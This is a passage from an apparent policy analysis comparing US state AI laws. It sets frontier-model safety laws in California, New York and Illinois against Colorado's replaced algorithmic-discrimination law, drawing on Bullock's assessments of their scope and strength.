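State laws offer a better comparison, because states mostly dealt with the two subjects separately. By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most capable models, while Colorado had replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The catastrophic-risk agenda thus did better on its own in the states than the rights agenda did.

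But the state laws on the most capable models require less and cover fewer companies. California's mainly requires a handful of large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a plan that Bullock calls "barebones". Colorado's original law regulated the use of AI much more broadly, which gave many more businesses a reason to oppose it. California's law is also much weaker than SB 1047, so advocates of the catastrophic-risk agenda had to give up a good deal to win there, even without the rights agenda attached.
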